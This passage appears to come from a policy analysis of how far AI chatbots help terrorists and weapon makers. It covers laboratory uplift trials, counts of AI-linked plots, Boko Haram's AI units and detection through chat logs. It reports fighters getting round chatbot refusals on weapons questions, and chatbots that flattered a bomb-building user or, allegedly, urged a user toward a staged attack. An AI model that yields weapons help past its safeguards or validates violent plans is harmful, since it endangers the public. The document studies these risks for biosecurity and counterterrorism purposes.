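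Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

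The participants had five tasks, which together resembled much of the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, and the trial couldn't rule out a sizable benefit. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance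 of detecting a tripling.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish, which means they expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated how well beginners would do in both groups. The specialists who graded attack plans for the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study may have made the same mistake.

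AI users did better on some of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Because the researchers tested four tasks separately, chance alone would produce at least one result that favorable about a fifth of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80 percent to 63 percent, and statistically significant. But people attended or missed sessions after the researchers had assigned them to groups, so this comparison isn't fully random.

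Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More of the AI group than of the other group reached every step except the last one in the DNA task. This is weaker evidence than the same result across 22 independent tests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and keep going. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

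| Study | People | AI models | Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Accuracy on computer and written tasks | About 5% | Over 17% |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | Finished the laboratory task at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Finished all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
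| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Finished the cell-growing task | 55% | 69% |

### Why was the gain at the bench smaller?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two larger studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is probably right, but the gap is less certain than the contrast between "four times" and "no difference" suggests. The range for the computer tasks, converted from odds to scores, starts at a gain of about 2.4 times, and the range for a typical laboratory task goes up to 2.6 times, so the two overlap slightly. The studies also used different people and tasks.

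One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both Cambridge groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. They may have needed to watch someone handle the equipment or see what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

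Another explanation is that the advice was bad. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND. They read the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong in the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them, which they could do at a desk.

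The original study counted 56 of the AI users as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore have been 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

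Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41 percent had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. On this estimate, correct choices by everyone would have about doubled the number of successes, which is a large gain for a step that takes no manual skill. The true gain may be smaller, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

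This weakens the most comforting reading of the trial, that a lack of manual skill will protect everyone however good the models become. But it doesn't show that manual skill is unimportant, since 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices still failed, even with a stocked laboratory and as many attempts as they could fit into eight weeks.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions much better, so they think future trials could find more uplift. But newer models still make serious mistakes in longer plans. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of planning similar DNA work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 30.6 percent. Its pass rate on the 50 tasks that involved developing a protocol was 27 percent, and with ten tries at each task it solved 36.

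Most of its failures were nearly correct plans with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. Few came from missing basic knowledge. Ten tries therefore help a beginner less than one might expect, because he would have to work out which plan was sound. Someone with a little training could do this better, and the September review likewise predicts that people with some university biology will benefit more from AI than complete novices.

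### Would the results carry over to a workshop?

None of these trials involved a gun or a bomb, so how well they apply to improvised weapons depends partly on which skills a maker needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They base these estimates on their own laboratory experience, not on a trial, but the Cambridge results are consistent with them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

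Workshop skills probably vary in much the same way. Using a drill takes less practice than working out why a mechanism fails only some of the time. AI seems most likely to help in the middle of that range, with common problems that have known solutions, because on paper it appeared to help most with correcting errors. The Nigerian pistol maker who trained for more than a year may have spent part of that time on such problems. He was also learning to make guns that customers would pay for, a higher standard than a lone attacker needs.

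AI might help more in a workshop than in the Cambridge laboratory. Many adults have used tools, while few have grown human cells, so more of them would know enough to ask good questions and notice a bad answer. Mechanical faults are also often visible, and a part that doesn't fit is easier to describe than cells that died overnight for no obvious reason. But some faults appear only in use, as when Stephan Balliet's guns jammed in Halle.

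Other differences point toward less uplift. Manuals and videos about tools and metalwork are plentiful, so people using only search would do better, and the virology task suggests that AI adds less when people already have the right document. The Cambridge participants also had free supplies and legal premises, and they didn't need to hide. A bomb maker does, and Kenney pointed out that practice can expose him. If he practices less as a result, AI has fewer chances to correct his mistakes.

 

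These obstacles probably outweigh the advantages for bombs. Guns are harder to judge because a maker can test and correct a gun more than once, and American hobbyists can do so legally and get advice from one another.

In Benda and Doctor's data, about 55 percent of the bomb plots that nobody foiled succeeded. If AI multiplied that figure by 1.4, the estimate for a typical laboratory task, and changed nothing else, the success rate for all plots would rise from 11 percent to about 16 percent. That would be a serious increase, but it probably would not show up in a few years of attack statistics. The calculation is rough, because nobody knows whether the laboratory figure applies to bombs, and the newest models may do better than those of mid-2025.

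A harmless workshop trial would be a better guide than any of these analogies. Researchers could ask beginners to build or repair an ordinary machine with several hidden faults, giving one group a search engine, another an AI model and a third an experienced mechanic on the telephone. The third group would show how much of a teacher's help a beginner can get from a distance, and comparing it with the AI group would show how much of that help a model can already supply. A fair number of people should be able to finish the task, because the Cambridge trial lost most of its statistical power when hardly anyone finished. If 30 percent of the search group succeeded, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a success rate of 45 percent in another group.

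## What has AI changed in real plots and armed groups?

AI now turns up regularly in terrorist plots, but no public case clearly shows that an attack succeeded because of it. The best evidence that AI has made attackers more capable comes from former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement that had weapons, mechanics and bomb makers before it had chatbots.

### Counting plots that involved AI

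In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager may have used AI to plan it. ICCT begins its October 2026 analysis with this arrest, then examines twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. The analysis excludes propaganda and focuses on the use of AI to prepare attacks, mainly in Europe and North America. ICCT had identified at least eleven such plots there since the start of 2025, so one of the twelve may be older or come from elsewhere. Its researchers judge that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities".

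Eleven is a small share of all plots and attacks. Europol recorded 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the European Union in 2025, and Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 plots and attacks in the United States. At that rate, there would have been about 220 by the end of October 2026, of which eleven is 5 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the definitions don't match and the 220 leaves out Britain and Canada. So many people now ask chatbots everyday questions that far more than one plotter in 20 has presumably used one. Most of that use probably never becomes public, or has too little to do with the attack to count.

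The number of documented plots involving commercial AI tools seems to be growing. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found a significant increase during 2025. Plotters used the tools to learn and plan faster, to visualize scenarios and to get step-by-step guidance that they could ask about as they went.

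Researchers disagree more about whether any of this gave plotters new abilities. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed an earlier, smaller set of three public cases and found none in which AI had provided a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. It was also unclear whether at least two of the three were terrorism at all. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, from May 2026, argues that AI lets extremists research targets and methods at a level that search engines could not offer. The two claims are compatible, because GNET assessed what plotters had visibly gained by then, while the later paper is about what AI makes possible.

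ICCT's list of AI plots can't show whether AI made plotters more successful, because ICCT chose the cases for their use of AI and the list doesn't show how similar plotters fared without it. Even a comparison with the historical baseline would be weak evidence with so few cases. Suppose all twelve had been bomb plots like those in Benda and Doctor's data, of which about 11 percent succeeded. One or two successes would then be normal, and at least four plots would have to succeed before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if AI had doubled the success rate to 22 percent, four or more would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

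Chatbot use also leaves unusually good evidence. Police who open a suspect's account may find every question and answer, all dated, while a suspect who learned the same thing from a borrowed book or a friend may leave no trace. AI can therefore seem to have contributed more to a plot than other sources simply because its use was recorded.

### Deaths linked to AI

Tech Against Terrorism's list is broader than ICCT's and covers mass violence as well as terrorism. Dexter Ingram, a former head of the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, reports in *The handler was the app* that by July 2026 the list had more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and "linked to more than 70 deaths".

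A death is linked to AI if the killer used AI to prepare the attack, but AI caused the death only if the victim would otherwise have lived. For example, the New Orleans attacker scouted the area with smart glasses, according to Broekaert and Clarke, who study how terrorists adopt technology. Counting the glasses as AI assistance would add 14 deaths to a list of AI-linked deaths, a fifth of Tech Against Terrorism's total. But he killed those people with a truck, and he could have scouted the street with an ordinary phone.

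The number of deaths that AI caused depends on how much deadlier it made the attacks on the list. If AI users killed 10 percent more people than they would have killed without it, AI caused about six of the 70 deaths. If they killed 40 percent more, it caused 20, and if they killed twice as many, it caused 35. Nobody has measured the percentage. It could be negative in some cases, since bad advice can ruin a weapon and a chat record can lead to an arrest.

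The total also leaves out attacks in which AI use was never discovered. AI may therefore have caused more or fewer than 70 deaths, and the only way to get a better estimate is to examine what AI contributed to particular cases.

### What would the attackers have done without AI?

Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas, had been a special forces soldier for years. He could get guns, rent a vehicle and travel without attracting attention. If the information ChatGPT gave him was already public, as OpenAI said, then without ChatGPT he would probably have searched for longer and caused a similar explosion. The blast also did so little harm that AI can't have added much to it.

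Michael Gann, whom police arrested in Manhattan in June 2025, looks more like the lone beginner described in most claims about uplift. Federal prosecutors accused him of making at least seven improvised bombs and leaving several on rooftops. He had reportedly asked AI for help making them. He had bought his materials online, so two of the usual obstacles, getting supplies and staying unnoticed while buying them, had not stopped him. The remaining obstacle was technique, where a chatbot could make a real difference.

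Many earlier bomb makers used printed manuals or a search engine, so Gann might have succeeded without AI. His earlier searches would be the most useful evidence of whether it made a difference. If he had tried for weeks to follow public instructions and succeeded only after consulting AI, that would be fairly convincing evidence that AI made him more capable. If he went straight to a chatbot because he looked everything up that way, that would suggest AI had replaced a search engine without adding much.

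The car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed more than a dozen people in November 2025, is much harder to credit to AI. Indian investigators linked the driver, a doctor, to a group that had collected almost three tonnes of bomb-making material. Any help from AI would have gone to educated people with accomplices, money and a very large stockpile. Without the chatbot, they would still have had nearly all of these advantages, and a smaller or less reliable bomb might still have killed many people in a crowded street.

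In the British case, the chatbot's most obvious contribution was encouragement. Ben Banham, a 38-year-old supermarket manager from Essex, was a "prepper" who stored food and planned to survive a disaster by living in the woods. When police raided his home in March 2026, they found containers of gunpowder and a home-made explosive device, and people had to leave 80 nearby properties. Banham pleaded guilty to possessing the device but denied intending to hurt anyone or damage anything. Columbia Gorge News reports on the evidence jurors saw at his September trial.

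Banham named ChatGPT "Prometheus", after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire for mankind, "just like you give me knowledge". His diary for July 2025 describes a "Project Prometheus" to make gunpowder for defending his home. It also mentions a last-resort device that could injure or kill, which he thought was still "a long way off". Police found a device about eight months later.

The project's name and the remark about knowledge suggest that Banham may have asked ChatGPT technical questions, but the messages read out in court were mostly about his fears and the law on self-defense. When he said people thought him paranoid, ChatGPT told him he was "paying attention in a world addicted to denial". The prosecutor said Banham had accepted this encouragement while ignoring warnings from people close to him.

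People have made gunpowder for centuries, so Banham could have learned how without AI. It is less clear whether he would have continued without it. He was already devoted to prepping and ignored his family, and he might have found the same approval on a forum. But people on forums disagree with one another, so a chatbot that usually agrees with its user may be a worse influence. The prosecution also chose which messages to read out, and ChatGPT sometimes urged caution, for example by telling him to stay "legally aware".

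The headline of The Conway Daily Sun's *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) is about blame, which is a separate question from uplift. A chatbot could deserve some blame for flattering a man with a dangerous hobby even if it added nothing to his skill.

A lawsuit in California alleges that a chatbot created the intent to attack. On September 29, 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport. He believed a truck was bringing a robot body for Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he thought was conscious and in love with him. The suit, brought by his father, alleges that Gemini had told him to intercept the truck and stage a catastrophic accident that would leave no witnesses. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself three days later. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis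 line, and no court has ruled on the claims.

If the allegations are true, Gavalas would almost certainly not have gone to the airport without the chatbot. Ingram writes that Gavalas had been using it for shopping lists and travel plans two months earlier. An effect like this would increase the number of attempts, which controlled tests don't measure. But one disputed case can't show how often this happens, and a person in that state of mind may plan poorly.

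In another British trial, prosecutors said that Mohamed Mohamoud, a 22-year-old who had been living in Bristol, traveled to Somalia in 2025 to join the Islamic State but could not find a guide. He then tried to make contact through an AI chatbot, according to MCAC's *Man went to Somalia ‘in attempt to join Isis’*, and his attempt to join failed. An armed group that fears informers wants someone it trusts to vouch for a recruit, which a chatbot can't do.

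### How Boko Haram organized its use of AI

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published the most detailed study of an armed group's use of AI. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews in north-eastern Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. These are the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and its rival, usually known as JAS.

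The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they had used. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes factions that consulted AI before, during and after their operations, whereas many analysts had thought that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and mainly for propaganda.

Before attacks, JAS members used AI to identify captured military equipment, fix faulty weapons and improve their bombs. During operations they asked it for tactical advice, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that a former JAS commander credited AI with making the group's explosions more powerful, and that the group learned about new types of device from chatbots.

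One former fighter said his group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Guerrillas have long used small, well-coordinated units, so the commanders could have learned this from a book or from other fighters. AI may still have mattered if it persuaded them to apply the lesson to their own losses, which a general book could not have discussed.

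Both factions set up AI units behind the front line. Their members asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to the Islamic State. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command.

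Foreign operatives did much of the teaching. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts and answered questions later. The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks, but former members said that people with enough training could usually get round the refusals. The study did not test whether this still works against the newest safeguards.

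Boko Haram's approach overcame a problem that many analysts expected to limit AI's usefulness to terrorists. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that such groups are often decentralized and short of money, and that few of their members are scientists or engineers who could make good use of advanced AI. Boko Haram's factions didn't need many such members, because they had a few trusted people do the work and let everyone else benefit from the answers. CSIS also argues that groups prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Boko Haram's experience fits that well, since it mostly used AI to improve bombs, raids and equipment it already had.

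### The motorcycle jumps

In one account from the study, the Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases, and ISWAP fighters were dying in them. Some members had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and they asked a chatbot how to do something similar. Mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, and the riders dug their own trenches to practice on.

Eighteen fighters died during the training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. If those 26 were everyone who tried, 69 percent of the riders died. In Ingram's account, the riders practiced until they stopped falling in and then captured the base. Leaving out the deaths makes the chatbot's advice sound much better than it was.

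"Trial and error can kill you," a former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training is hard to reconcile with that claim. The group got the idea from the film and had AI's advice, but still lost 18 men to trial and error. Without the advice, more might have died, or the group might have dropped the idea and lost nobody.

ISWAP still got what it wanted because it could withstand the losses. Eight riders who could cross a trench were apparently enough to help in an attack. Someone working alone and facing the same odds would most likely have died on the first serious attempt, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

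### Why might a group gain more than a beginner?

A chatbot's advice is more useful to people who can act on it. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the AI teams included bomb makers, gun specialists and engineers. Such people know which questions to ask and can often tell when an answer is wrong. A skilled bomb maker might be able to correct an answer that would defeat or kill a novice, much as an experienced biologist might correct one of the flawed DNA plans.

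An armed group in remote territory can also practice openly, which few bomb plotters in Europe or the United States can do. Boko Haram had to fear the army, but it could set off a test bomb without anyone calling the police. It could then tell the chatbot what had happened and try again. A chatbot probably helps most when its users can repeatedly test its advice and report back.

The same help from AI adds more successful attacks when the attacker is already good at the other steps. Suppose AI raises the chance of making a weapon that works from 30 to 45 percent for both a beginner and an armed group. If the beginner gets through all the other steps 10 percent of the time, his overall chance of success rises from 3 to 4.5 percent. If the group gets through them 80 percent of the time, its chance rises from 24 to 36 percent. Both chances grow by half, but AI adds 12 successes per 100 attempts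 by the group and only 1.5 per 100 by beginners. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the group is better at the other steps. The group will also make many more attempts, and one useful answer from AI can improve all of them.

An experienced group could gain less in proportion than a beginner because its experts, like the artisans who make guns in West Africa, already know much of what a chatbot could tell them. If AI raised the beginner's chance of making a working weapon from 10 to 40 percent and the group's from 70 to 77 percent, the beginner would succeed at this step four times as often and the group a tenth more often. If the chances for the other steps stayed the same, the beginner's overall chance of success would rise by three percentage points and the group's by 5.6. So the beginner can have by far the larger uplift while the group causes most of the added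 harm.

Researchers have mostly run controlled tests on beginners, partly because they cannot recruit experienced bomb makers. The testimony from Nigeria suggests that these tests may miss a large part of the danger. A harmless workshop trial could include both beginners and experienced mechanics, and measure how many more machines each group repaired with AI, along with the percentage improvement.

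### How reliable is the testimony?

Juelich had unusually good access to interviewees. She has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it takes a lot of trust-building to get people to talk about this subject. She interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her a chance to check their stories. Several details, such as the restricted access and the 18 deaths, don't flatter the group, so it is less likely that the interviewees were simply boasting.

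Small Wars Journal dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Former members described training sessions that continued into 2025, so at least some of the interviews must be from that year or later. Small Wars Journal may have confused the period the interviewees described with the dates of the interviews. Either way, much of the testimony concerns AI models considerably weaker than those of late 2026.

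The testimony is much better evidence that Boko Haram used AI than that AI made it deadlier. The 27 former members who agreed to talk may not be typical of the group. A former bomb maker might also find it easier to say that the group got its instructions from AI than to describe his own role. Since ordinary fighters received answers through their commanders, some may not have known whether a piece of advice came from a chatbot, a trainer or the commander himself.

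The trainers are the biggest difficulty in judging AI's effect. Juelich found that knowledge of AI was moving between groups by the same routes that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If the foreign operatives who taught commanders to use AI also taught them to build better bombs, the bombs would have improved even without a chatbot. A former member who remembers bigger explosions after the operatives came can't tell which kind of training caused them.

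Boko Haram killed thousands of people a year in the mid-2010s, before chatbots existed. Its death toll has changed with military offensives and fighting between the factions, so a rise or fall since 2023 would be weak evidence about AI. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Juelich still calls the threat "present and growing". Her evidence supports that description of the use of AI, but the growth in harm is an inference.

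Only some commanders attended the training sessions, and they did so at different times. A stronger study could therefore compare attacks by their units before and after the training with attacks by units whose commanders had not yet attended. Because the leaders presumably chose their most promising commanders, the study would have to compare changes in each unit's record. If trained units' bombs failed less often soon after each session, that would be good evidence that the training worked. The study still could not separate the effect of AI from that of whatever else the visitors taught, unless captured laptops showed what the units had asked and which answers they had used.

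DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has also used AI to help modify its drones. They infer this from the group's drone use, so there is even less evidence about AI's effect than there is for Boko Haram.

### Chat records as evidence

Using a chatbot can also get a plotter caught. Darren Shida Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, wrote to ChatGPT about threats against a former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI. A court sentenced him to eight years of probation, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026). The case did not involve terrorism, but it shows that a company can alert the authorities to a user they might otherwise have missed.

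More often, the records become important after an arrest. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court* (2026) explains that chatbot conversations are appearing in more American court cases and don't have the legal privilege that protects what people tell their lawyers. They can be especially useful for proving intent. Banham admitted having the explosive device, so the dispute at his trial was over what he meant to do with it, and the prosecution used his messages and diary to argue its case. Such evidence can help convict a plotter, but it doesn't show that AI use led the police to him.

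A fairly small rise in early detection could cancel out a substantial technical gain from AI. In Benda and Doctor's data, police foiled 80 percent of bomb plots and 11 percent succeeded. If AI made the plots that nobody foiled 1.4 times as successful, the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task, police would need to foil about 86 percent of all plots to keep the overall success rate at 11 percent.

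It is uncertain whether chat records could provide those six, because real plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a company's system detects 90 percent of plotters but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. For every million users, it would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, 0.9 plotters. The company would then have to work out which of them to report, and many of the innocent ones would be novelists, students or people making a bad joke.

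Plotters who think someone may be reading their conversations can also hide their purpose or switch to another model. An open-weight model running on a person's own computer sends nothing to a company, although police may find the conversations if they seize the machine. The plotters a company catches are therefore likely to be the less careful ones. Catching them would still be worthwhile, because careless people commit violence too.

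Investigators may learn more about organized groups from their AI accounts than from their chatbot conversations. Boko Haram's AI units depended on paid subscriptions and contacts abroad, and both leave records that investigators could follow from one person to the next. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, which counters online threats, have seen extremists on the messaging app Telegram sharing links to their chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Sharing an account saves money and spreads know-how, but one arrest could then expose everyone who used it.

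## Does the record of guns and bombs apply to stronger AI and deadlier weapons?

The record is a good guide to why few people attack and why most plots fail. It is a weaker guide to what AI will do for attackers, because AI can answer questions and carry out tasks, which manuals could not. It is weakest as a guide to how much harm a single biological attack could do.

Skeptics about AI uplift often rely on an argument from history, which runs roughly like this:

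1. Instructions for making weapons have been public for decades.
2. Attacks with home-made weapons stayed rare anyway.
3. Something other than a lack of instructions must therefore have held attackers back.
4. AI mostly supplies instructions, so it will not add many attacks.

The argument is strongest for lone beginners trying to make ordinary bombs in rich countries, but even there it proves less than it seems to.

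### Testing the argument

Anyone could get instructions for guns and bombs, but public instructions are useless to a reader who can't follow them or spot their mistakes. Tech Against Terrorism tried to allow for this in its test of 27 models. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The group then graded the model's answer against those results. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information. That is a low threshold, but the baseline assumes a competent searcher, so the gap is probably wider for a beginner.

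Attacks have been rare mainly in rich and peaceful countries. Ryan Brobst points out in Breaking Defense that terrorists worldwide kill thousands of people a year with conventional guns and explosives. The rarity of attacks therefore can't be used as evidence that the obstacles will stop attackers in places where an armed group already attacks every week.

The rarity of attacks also doesn't show by itself that obstacles other than understanding the instructions prevent most of them. If nearly everyone who reads a bomb manual understands it and later obstacles stop them, a better explanation adds few attacks. But suppose only 20 readers in 100 understand it and the later obstacles are the same. An adviser who raised that number to 80 would quadruple attacks, provided the extra 60 people were as able as the first 20. Very few attacks follow the manual's publication in either case, so we can't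 tell from the history of manuals which case is closer to the truth.

The rest of the record is mixed. Poor workmanship seems to have held back the makers of zip guns more than ignorance did, but printed guns spread only after their designs improved and printers became cheaper.

The claim that AI mostly supplies instructions was fairly accurate for the first chatbots. It has aged worse than the rest of the argument.

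### What AI adds to a manual

CSIS accepts that much of the information useful for planning an attack is already online, but considers the main change to be how quickly AI can organize it and tailor it to a user. AI can also help people improve on failed attempts by explaining a problem and suggesting what to try next. The table matches these and other differences to the obstacles that stopped past attackers.

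| What AI adds | Bottleneck it could ease | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fitted to the user | Written knowledge | Strong for written tasks, weak for finished practical work |
| Fault-finding | Practical skill | Fewer major errors in written biology tasks, and testimony from Boko Haram |
| Translation | Written knowledge | Common in propaganda, but Brobst's example for weapons is hypothetical |
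| Reading and making images | Practical skill | Little, and some of it unfavorable |
| Carrying out tasks | Organization | Strong for work on computers, limited for physical work |
| Coaching without a human coach | Secrecy | Extremists discuss it, but chat records also expose users |

AI's help with finding faults may matter most, because a manual can't respond when something goes wrong. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were being killed. The group still had its propaganda and written guidance, but it had lost much of the engineers' skill. A chatbot might have helped their replacements relearn the general principles, but not the group's own lessons unless somebody had written them down.

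In Brobst's example of translation, al-Qaeda-linked militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They use AI to translate a Russian manual and an English video into Bambara, a West African language, and their next attacks are more successful. Every step is plausible. But armed groups also recruit former soldiers and people who speak several languages, so the militants might have learned to use the gun without AI, only a week later. A week could still matter to a group that often captures equipment.

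Images could help with problems that are hard to put into words, but the evidence so far is thin. In the laboratory studies, one early video tool misled its users, and many participants preferred YouTube to any AI model. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly say that a man accused over the 2025 Delhi bombing learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much either contributed.

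An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps with little supervision, could take over some of the research and planning that members of a group would otherwise share. OpenAI rates its model GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", a lower level, for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI defines the levels differently for each field, but agents may well be further ahead in work done entirely on computers.

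Physical work is harder to test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its results. Even a perfect score would not show how the model would cope with a spoiled sample or a broken machine. A lone attacker is also unlikely to have an automated laboratory for an agent to run.

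Of the differences, coaching affects secrecy most directly. Islamic State operatives known as "virtual planners" used to send supporters messages guiding them through attacks, and Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over more of that role. A human coach may be an undercover officer, or the police may seize his phone. On the Islamic State's main chat server, supporters have discussed running models on their own computers so that no company sees their questions. Many users are less careful. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT records mixed violent fantasies with questions about explosives, though investigators found no imminent plot.

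### The case that AI only brings efficiency

Skeptical terrorism researchers accept most of these differences but expect them to save attackers time rather than give them new abilities. CSIS predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. A terrorist group that tries a new type of bomb and fails loses time, money and standing with its supporters, and testing the bomb first may alert the police. Familiar weapons avoid much of that risk. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS.

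Terrorists adopted newspapers, television and social media early, but they usually chose weapons that were cheap and close at hand. If they use AI the same way, it will change their propaganda well before it changes their attacks. Chatbots also make mistakes, and an attacker who trusts a wrong answer may be worse off than one who never consulted a chatbot.

Warnings about terrorists and new technology have often been wrong. President Obama said in 2009 that terrorist attacks could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

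Skeptics have been wrong too. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and other analysts dismissed early concerns about drones. They had pictured terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, but militants adapted small ones instead. Brian Fishman, who used to study al-Qaeda at the US military academy at West Point, recalls in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that he and his colleagues wondered in 2007 why the group was making so little use of social media. Three years later it was using social media in earnest. Limited use of AI for attacks today is therefore weak evidence about its use over the next few years.

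### Hadley's two replies

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with nearly all of the skeptics' account of how terrorists choose their tools but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion.

One of his replies is that skeptics imagine a single answer that enables someone to build a bomb. In a long exchange, a model that withholds the dangerous details may still correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt, or make the user feel that someone takes the project seriously. Small gains at several steps multiply, so the total effect could be large even if no single answer helps much.

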